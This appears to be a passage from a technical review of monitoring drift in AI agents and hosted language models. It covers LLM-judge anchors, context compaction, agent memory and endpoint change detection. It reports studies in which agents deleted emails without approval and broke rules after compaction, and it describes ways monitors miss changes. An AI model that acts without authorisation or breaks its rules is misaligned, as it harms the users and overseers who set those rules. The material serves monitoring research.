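A monitor that tracks only the overall error rate can miss a serious problem in one type of work. Suppose medical claims are a tenth of the agent's work and the error rate on them rises from 5% to 20%. If the error rate on the rest stays at 5%, the overall rate rises only to 6.5%, which is below the insurer's tolerance of 7%. More data would only strengthen the evidence that the overall rate is acceptable.

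Li's main monitor runs a separate test for each combination of topic and grading criterion. In one experiment, answers became less helpful only on creative tasks, and the cheap judge's scores didn't show the decline. A monitor that pooled the topics missed it in every run, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. The separate tests detected it in almost no runs at 10%, half at 20% and about 72% at 30%.

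Splitting the data raises the wealth needed for an alarm and leaves each test with only its own topic's items. With 30 tests instead of five, the wealth needed must rise from 50 to 300 to keep the overall false-alarm limit. An insurer that divided its claims into hundreds of small groups might have too few reviews in each to detect anything.

The full design cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. Scoring every item with the cheap judge accounts for 0.125 of this, since each call costs an eighth as much as a call to the strong judge. The strong judge's sample adds about 0.3 and the anchors about 0.2. A cheaper version of the design cost 0.21 but missed most declines in the system. Neither cost includes the human work of grading the anchors. The full version detected 41 of 60 declines on answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

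### What the anchors cannot catch

Anchor items reveal a change in the judge only if the change affects their scores. If insurers start to receive claims with AI-generated photographs and the updated judge misreads them, an anchor set that predates such claims will not reveal the problem. The monitor would then report the lower scores as a change in the agent. Li's anchor test also pools all topics, so it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

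*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) shows that a judge's grading can change unevenly between versions. Old and new versions of several models graded the same machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the 48 anchors, but by only 0.11 on 220 other proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the wider pool (0.73).

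An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Gemma 4 was much stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. With the right mix of weak and strong anchors, the average gap would not have changed. A useless judge that gave every item the old average score would pass Li's test for the same reason.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing specific comments on each. On code reviews, the same model's scores still separated good work from bad, so anchors made of code would not have revealed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on anchors from the judge's own field before a new version goes into use. The operator should check first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed, and last whether the average has moved. Recalibrating the scores can correct only a change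 in the average.

The human grades can also go out of date. Suppose the anchors include claims for the kind of water damage covered by the earlier court ruling, and these claims were graded before the ruling. Once the judge had information about the ruling, it would correctly start marking rejections of these claims as wrong, and its grades would no longer match the human ones. The comparison would indicate that the judge had changed, and the insurer might dismiss a correct alarm about the agent.

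Li suggests regrading the anchors periodically and measuring a new baseline gap. This would fix outdated grades, but it could also hide a gradual change in the judge, just as re-estimating the agent's error rate every 90 days can hide a slow drift. Both of Li's real judge changes were abrupt, so the experiments don't test how well anchors detect slow changes in a judge. Regular human reviews of randomly chosen current items avoid this problem and also cover new kinds of input, but the operator has to keep paying for them.

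## Experiments on agents whose context and memory build up

An agent's answer depends on both the current input and what it has read and done earlier. Its behaviour can therefore change even when its weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history outgrows this limit, the agent replaces it with a summary or selection, a step called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), anything the agent discards does not reach the model in later steps. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, and some work from other agents' outputs. As a result, an agent may decide two identical claims differently.

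### How an agent loses an instruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, access to an email inbox. They asked it to suggest deletions but added "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software compacted the history, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30.

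The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary also restated the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which may explain some of the remaining deletions.

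Prohibitions may also weaken during a long task before any compaction, according to *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). By turn 25, the model's attention is divided between a prohibition from turn 2 and 23 turns of other text.

During compaction, the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so no summary that discards information is guaranteed to keep everything a later step needs. The next compaction then summarises that summary. A prompt from the open-source assistant OpenClaw, reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), includes the instruction to "prune stale, duplicate, or superseded details", and a model can easily mistake an old rule that still applies for a stale detail.

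A summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents summaries in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. In later sessions, the agent relied on those results without checking them. Similarly, a summary could turn a claims agent's note that an adjuster was considering a payment into a note that the adjuster had approved it.

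Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different instructions into long histories and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. This test may have been harder than normal use, because many of the histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, so an early instruction could look finished. But even in real coding tasks, summaries kept at most 28.6% of naturally occurring instructions. A separate small model that read only the user's messages and maintained a list of instructions kept more than 90% of them.

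### Broken rules after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Later in the session, the agent received a request that would break the rule, and a program checked what it did. With the full history available, no agent broke a rule. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of 189 episodes.

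The size of the effect depends on the set-up and the task. Chen used a tight word limit for the summaries, and violations became rarer with a looser one. Violations rose by 67 percentage points for a rule to write only in English, but did not rise for a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number.

To isolate the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. GLM broke the rule in 60% of episodes when the summary left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rule in 7% to 13% of episodes, but GLM itself did so in 53% when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek. An insurer's agent could therefore get worse even if only the summarising model changes.

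An operator can check whether a rule is still in the compacted text without waiting for labels. Three LLM judges re-examined 81 of Chen's episodes. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where most judges found it in the summary, and broke it in 40% of the other 63. This check can't catch every violation, because in the two inbox sessions the agent deleted emails despite the instruction.

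An agent may compact its history many times during a long run. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted the configuration files of 20 real agents with Claude Code's own prompt, halving the text each time. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10%. Heavy losses were likely, because five halvings leave about 3% of the text. If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, 4% would have survived all five, so the later rounds removed a smaller share on average than the first.

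This experiment measured whether the text survived and did not measure how agents behaved. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that task errors rise faster than linearly with the number of compactions, but notes that no existing benchmark can test this.

### Why task success can hide the loss

Compaction often does little harm to an agent's performance on its main task. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of a set of command-line tasks when its history was compacted at 32,000 tokens, and 59.2% with its full context. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports little change for stronger data-analysis agents, though in one weaker group the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

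*CompAct-Bench* (2026) found larger losses. Agents succeeded 68.5% of the time with the best compaction method, and 56.7% on average, on tasks they had always completed without compaction. Compaction methods and tasks differ too much for a single estimate of the damage.

An agent can stop following its rules without its success rate falling. If it forgets to ask for approval, it may finish more tasks than before, and an insurer that tracks only the number of completed claims could mistake this for an improvement.

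### Memory that lasts between sessions

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 sessions, and up to 200 in some experiments, without changing the models' weights. At ten checkpoints they asked questions with known answers, taking care not to alter the memory. The table shows results after 50 sessions for four systems using Claude Haiku 5.5:

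| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| Running summary | 60% | 24 points | 35% |
| Notes managed by the model | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
| MemoryOS, which stores and retrieves memory units | 0% | 22 points | 81% |

Even an agent that kept every fact could fail to find the right one among similar entries. The notes worked well with this model, but with the older GPT-4o-mini they lost 76% of the facts. Replacing the model that maintains the memory could also cause sudden losses. In one system that repeatedly rewrote its memory, replacing the model at session 30 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points compared with keeping the same model.

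Many proxies would miss this kind of decline. As similar entries accumulated, an agent that searched its full history rarely said it didn't know, and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. Zhu and colleagues caution that asking for only a value discouraged the agent from admitting ignorance. But when they asked it to carry out tasks instead, most of the failed replies still looked complete. Testing the agent on questions with known answers reveals such errors at once, even when the labels for real claims take 60 days to arrive.

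### Does drift keep growing?

*Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift, followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens. All of them drifted further from their assigned goal in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to abandon it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents in a stock-trading simulation usually kept to their goal under such pressure. But when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its behaviour.

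*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more dramatic figures for groups of agents. In 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. Drifting systems had a task success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The study did not measure deployed agents. The acceleration is a property of Rath's model and is therefore a hypothesis to test on real agents.

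In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift in three open models settled at a stable level over conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. The researchers measured drift as the KL divergence between each model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The divergence varied from turn to turn around the stable level, and in the customer task, reminders of the goal reduced it by 6% to 12%.

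They interpret this as a force that pulls a drifting model back. To test the idea, they fitted the equation

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise,

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t, and treated a negative b as evidence of such a force. But b would also be about −1 if each turn simply varied at random around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Four of the six estimates were between −0.96 and −1.25. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. The equation then multiplies any deviation from the average by −1.44 at each turn, so the swings would grow instead of settling.

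Conversations this short don't show what happens over hundreds of turns. The measure would also miss any drift that GPT-4.1 shared with the tested model. *AMEL* (2026) covers longer histories and also finds a limit to the effect of accumulated context. Earlier verdicts in the context biased a model's later judgements, but the bias was about as strong after 50 verdicts as after five.

The studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Random variation in wording and the influence of recent text can level off, whereas an agent can't recover a deleted instruction unless someone supplies it again. None of the measurements on real agents shows drift growing without limit. But drift that levels off can still be harmful, for example if the agent has permanently stopped asking for approval.

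### E-valuator: testing a run while it is under way

An operator may want to stop a failing run before it finishes. Many agents have a verifier, a model that scores each step, but stopping a run whenever its score looks low gives no guarantee about false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) turns these scores into a sequential test of the hypothesis that the run will succeed.

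The method needs past runs with known outcomes and splits them into two sets. On the first, it trains a classifier for each step t that estimates the probability of success, gₜ, from all the scores so far. If π is the usual success rate, the evidence of failure is

Mₜ = [(1 − gₜ) / gₜ] × [π / (1 − π)].

M estimates how many times as likely the scores are in a failing run as in a successful one. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, M is 1 when the classifier also estimates an 80% chance of success, 4 when it estimates 50% and 16 when it estimates 20%.

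If these ratios were exact, M would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms to α. Because they are estimates, E-valuator sets the threshold from the second set of runs. It records the highest M each successful run reached and chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, the chance of ever flagging a successful run is at most α. This holds for runs of any length if new successful runs resemble the old ones.

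With the total false-alarm rate limited to 5%, split as in the experiments into α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, the method can raise an alarm only if the second set contains at least 116 successful runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%:

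| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw scores | 84% | 60% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

Two methods kept within the limit, and E-valuator found more than twice as many failing runs as the other. On a set of mathematics problems, with a limit of 30%, it flagged failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. These limits are too loose for many uses. Even at 5%, an insurer that makes 950 correct decisions a day could mistakenly stop about 47 of them.

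### A failing run and a changing population

The claims agent normally makes 50 mistakes a day, so a test that identifies one of them can't show whether the agent is getting worse. Drift within runs doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is getting worse from day to day either. If every claim starts with an empty context and the agent becomes less careful after 30 steps, it may do so in the same way every day, which keeps the daily error rate constant. The rate rises if claims get longer, so that more runs pass 30 steps, or if the agent's memory carries mistakes from one claim to the next.

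An operator could monitor the daily share of flagged runs as a proxy for the error rate. With E-valuator's results on HotpotQA, an increase in the error rate from 5% to 8% would raise that share only from 33.4% to 34.8%, because E-valuator also flags many correct runs. By the first-order formula, a CUSUM with an average run length of a million claims would take about 31 days to detect this increase, compared with 14 days for the LLM judge in the earlier example.

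The flags are also hard to interpret if the population has changed. E-valuator's guarantee depends on successful runs looking as they did during calibration. If successful runs now take more steps or get lower scores, E-valuator may flag more of them even though the agent makes no more mistakes. Recalibration would lag by 60 days, as it does for an LLM judge.

### Why whole runs are safer units than steps

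The steps within a run depend on each other, because the agent works on the same claim and builds on its earlier actions. If it loses a rule at step 10, it may break that rule at every later step. Suppose each run has 20 steps, and the scores of any two steps in a run have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the run's average score is then

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

times what it would be with independent steps, so the 20 scores provide only about as much information as two independent ones. A CUSUM that counted them as 20 separate observations would raise far too many false alarms.

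Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a different unit, made up of a prompt, its response and the next prompt. They measure how strongly each message shapes the next, without labels. Consecutive units overlap, since each message belongs to more than one. Hafez and colleagues have not yet measured a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

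Testing one value per run is safer, such as whether the agent broke a rule or what share of its steps a judge flagged. Steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, but the runs must still be independent. A shared memory can make runs dependent, because one false entry may affect hundreds of claims. If an error stays in memory for weeks, the earlier remedy for clustered errors, treating each day as one observation, doesn't help.

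Repeating a fixed set of tasks removes variation in the incoming claims. The operator first has to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed, because identical prompts can produce different outputs (*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, 2026). However, runs of the same task can also give similar results. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that exceed their permissions, tasks that showed the problem at least once in four runs showed it in about 83% to 86% of those runs. Running 100 tasks four times each therefore reveals little more about how common the problem is across tasks than running each once. The repeats are more useful for comparing the same task on different days.

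The fixed tasks also have to recreate the conditions that cause drift. Tasks too short to trigger compaction can't show that the agent loses rules when it summarises, and tasks that start with an empty memory can't expose errors in the memory it uses for real claims. An insurer could run some long tasks with a copy of the current memory and others with a copy saved at launch. If only the runs with the current memory get worse, the memory is the likely cause. If both get worse, the model or the surrounding software has probably changed.

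## Outside measurements of hosted language models

Many companies that run agents rent the underlying language model from a provider. They reach it through an endpoint, a named internet service whose inner workings they can't see, and the provider can change what runs under that name. Outside researchers look for such changes by sending the same prompts to an endpoint at different times. Because the prompts stay fixed, any change in the answers must come from the service or from chance, rather than from an input shift.

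### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early measurement is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered the versions separately, so the study compared known releases and did not look for silent changes, which a provider makes without telling users.

In the first draft of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, GPT-4 was tested on whether it could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers were prime, so the accuracy score was just the percentage of "yes" answers.

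A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed this out and added a test on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 went from calling almost every number prime in its March version to calling almost every number composite in its June version. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. On this evidence, all four versions were about equally bad at the task.

In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version was 84.0% accurate and the June version 51.1%. On the primes alone, the June version still scored 2.4%. It called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so about half of its answers were correct.

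A simple shortcut could produce the March version's 84% score. The composites were a random sample from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that checked only the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84%. This shortcut would have failed on the essay's test, which used only composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but the essay notes that the model often listed the possible factors without dividing by any of them. The March score therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 could ever test for primes reliably.

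### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

The essay distinguishes what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for each update. Providers regularly adjust behaviour afterwards through fine-tuning, which is further training that is much cheaper. An update can therefore stop a model from using an ability it still has.

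Several of Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4 fit this explanation:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code, with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering multi-step questions through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
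| Giving an answer to opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The prompt for the prime number questions included an instruction to think step by step. Answers averaged 638 characters from the March version and four from the June version. When the prompt instead requested a direct answer, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the original gap came from the June version no longer writing out steps.

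The happy-number task is a useful check because its answer is a count, so a habit of answering "yes" or "no" can't explain the fall. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. On this task too, the June version wrote almost nothing before answering.

In the code tests, the June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail when a testing site ran them directly. With the marks removed, more programs passed than in March. On the multi-step questions, however, the March version had often failed to use the format that the search software expected. The same update could therefore break one company's software and fix another's.

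The distinction matters to an operator mainly in choosing a remedy. A new prompt may restore an ability that the model still has, but until someone writes that prompt, the claims agent makes as many mistakes as it would if the ability were gone.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary by chance. On the opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. An average score can hide much of a change. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by only about four percentage points, although 12.2% of its answers changed.

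### Comparing samples of outputs

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers, and detecting a small drop requires many of them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require grading. It compares a sample of the endpoint's current answers with a sample from a reference, such as the same endpoint at an earlier date, and tests whether both could come from the same distribution.

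Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a measure of similarity between two answers. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which the answers have the same token. The squared discrepancy is

average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

Suppose the claims agent receives the same test claim repeatedly and answers with a single word. It used to approve the claim 90% of the time and now approves it 70% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.58, and an old and a new one with probability 0.66. Adding the first two probabilities and subtracting twice the third gives 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. The result would be zero if nothing had changed.

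The test can compute a p-value by repeatedly shuffling the two samples together, splitting them at random, and recording how often the result is at least as large as the value from the original split. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save money.

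In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The study tested whether providers served the original model, so it doesn't show how often endpoints change over time.

The test is weaker in other settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, often at about the rate expected by chance. False alarms also accumulate when the test is repeated with fresh samples, as they do when claims are tested daily at the 5% significance level.

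### Log-probability tracking

Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. A small change can show up in these numbers long before it alters the text.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. They average each token's log-probability over the old responses and over the new ones, then calculate

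S = (1/n) × (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + … + |āₙ − b̄ₙ|),

where n is the number of different tokens returned, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the old and new averages for token i. If two tokens' averages move from −0.50 to −0.55 and from −1.20 to −1.05, S is (0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10. As in model equality testing, random shuffles determine whether S is larger than chance would explain.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. The table gives each method's AUC, which here is the probability that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one (guessing would give 0.5).

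| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap widely, so the overall AUC doesn't establish that log-probabilities are better than algebra questions. The difference in cost is far clearer. Log-probabilities were also better at detecting very small changes, reliably revealing the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions were reliable only when one weight in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half the weights were.

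The main limitation is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

### A survey of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Seven of the ten providers had at least one suspected change, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

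Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, but most of the monitored endpoints served such models. Users might expect these models to be especially stable because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so the survey can't show how many of the 37 were real or how many others it missed.

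An alarm required S to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the alarms. Some of the changes may still have been trivial. In one case the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

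Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these endpoints called B3IT. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token.

Such prompts become extremely sensitive at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. If token A's raw score exceeds token B's by d, and no other token comes close, the model chooses A with probability

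1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, this is 50% at every temperature. Now suppose an update gives A a lead of just 0.01. At T = 1, the probability rises to 50.25%, and confirming so small a difference would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At T = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. If ten requests then all return A, the change is fairly clear, because a tied prompt would give ten identical answers only about once in 500 attempts.

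An ordinary prompt has the opposite problem. If A already leads by 2, the model always chooses it at T = 0.001, both before and after the update. For two tokens, the paper's signal-to-noise formula reduces to

p(1 − p) × (change in the lead)² / T²,

where p is the probability of A. At a tie, p(1 − p) remains ¼ as the temperature falls, so the signal grows without limit. Otherwise p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal vanishes.

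Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers attribute them to rounding and small variations in computation. B3IT finds ties by sending random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping any that give more than one answer. The search misses a tied prompt a quarter of the time, because all three answers are the same. Three attempts per prompt is still the most efficient choice unless more than 75% of prompts are tied. With up to 1,000 prompts, the search found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints.

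In tests on altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text, a zero-temperature version of model equality testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much. These tests covered more models and smaller changes than the earlier comparison, so the two studies' AUCs aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log-probability survey, but the samples of endpoints differed, so greater sensitivity may not be the reason. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different, newer one. Two others may be related to another entry.

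Border inputs work less well on some of the newest models. B3IT failed on two endpoints that reasoned before answering but hid the reasoning, because the first token was not visible. The set of 131 endpoints also excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which leaves out the most expensive models.

### Changes behind a fixed version name

Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that Google offers names that always point to its latest stable Gemini model, and that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" has pointed to a succession of models. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, suggests that the model will stay the same.

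Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined how stable the systems behind model names are. From March to May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, four of which included a date. OpenAI returned a code with each response, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. The most stable name returned 37 different codes, and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses from any name.

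These codes describe the software and hardware as well as the model, and OpenAI doesn't document exactly what they mean, so a new code doesn't prove that the answers changed. The log-probability survey found nothing on OpenAI's endpoints, and it probably would have if every new code marked an important change in behaviour, although it covered an earlier period. The changes in code do show that a dated name doesn't identify one fixed system.

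Other researchers have repeated behavioural tests on models with the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in long conversations in August 2025. Two months later, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, so a change in the test itself is a less likely explanation. But Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that the provider can redirect the GPT-5 name used in this test to updated versions.

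*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more abrupt change in a model with a dated version name. The study examined how a model acting as an evaluator shapes an agent's preferences. With gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator, the main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. Chance can't account for the difference, but the zeros might also have come from a small formatting change that stopped the software from reading the answers, as formatting marks did in Chen and colleagues' code test.

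A change can also affect one behaviour without changing a closely related one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias halved between June and August, while a similar component stayed the same. The model also reasoned before 59% of its answers in June, but before all of them when the researchers later tried to recreate the earlier condition.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated some fairness audits after a year and others after five weeks. The results were consistent with gpt-4.1 having changed over the year and claude-fable-5-1 over the five weeks, although their names stayed the same. It is often impossible to tell from providers' documents whether such a change happened, because the providers publish dates for replacing one named model with another, but not for changes in how they run a model under the same name.

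### Random variation and hardware

Even at zero temperature, an endpoint can give different answers to the same prompt. Providers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, and different batch sizes lead to slightly different rounding. They may also send successive requests to different kinds of hardware. If a reference sample comes from a single quiet hour, normal variation at busier times could be mistaken for a model update, so it is safer to spread the sample over several days.

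With B3IT, a naive alarm would often go off by chance. An unchanged prompt with two tied tokens gives three identical answers in a quarter of checks, so with five such prompts, at least one would do so on 76% of days. In their live monitoring, the researchers counted a change only if the average distance from the reference sample crossed a threshold and stayed on the new side for at least four days.

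*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into numerical representations and compares them with a baseline sample. It combines the p-values from these comparisons over time using e-values, the measures of evidence behind betting tests, and starts a new baseline after each alarm.

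Monitoring of Kimi K2 at several providers in November 2025 raised no alarms at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, but nearly every check at DeepInfra raised one. Such constant alarms probably reflect an endpoint that always varies, perhaps because it uses several kinds of hardware, more than a long series of updates. In another case, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm had detected a real change, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse.

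### Missed behaviours and harmless changes

A single generic prompt can reveal changes unrelated to its subject, because fine-tuning usually alters weights throughout a model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. But a provider might adjust only a safety filter or the usual length of answers, which might not affect the first token after "x". A provider that recognised the monitoring prompts could also keep sending them to the old model.

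Kaplan found another way a behavioural test can miss a change. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even with three quarters of the training advice harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could expose a problem the test missed.

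The opposite problem is an alarm about a change too small to matter. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many updates that leave the claims agent's error rate at 5%. The size of the statistic is only a rough guide to harm. Gao and colleagues found that, on coding tasks, differences in their statistic explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

After an alarm from a cheap monitor, an insurer could rerun the agent on old labelled claims to check whether it had become worse. Suppose an update introduces errors on 4% of claims and corrects them on another 1%, so the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. About 500 claims would be enough for the increase to reach three standard errors. Anchor items serve the same purpose for a hosted LLM judge.

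### Slow change

Almost all the controlled tests used abrupt changes. Chauvin and colleagues' altered models covered a wide range of sizes, but each test compared an original with one finished alteration. Leshin and colleagues made five kinds of sudden change to a model they hosted themselves. Their monitor detected four at the next hourly check. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, was also made all at once but took 18 checks to detect, so accumulating evidence can reveal a small change that one comparison misses.

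Whether a method can detect slow change depends largely on what it compares new answers with:

| Method | Comparison | Likely effect of a slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A reference sample that the user chooses | Grows if the user keeps an old reference |
| Log-probability survey | The previous 24 hourly responses | Stays small however long the drift lasts |
| B3IT | A fixed reference sample | Can break a tie early and then look like an abrupt change |
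| Stability Monitor | A baseline kept until the next alarm | Accumulates until it triggers an alarm |

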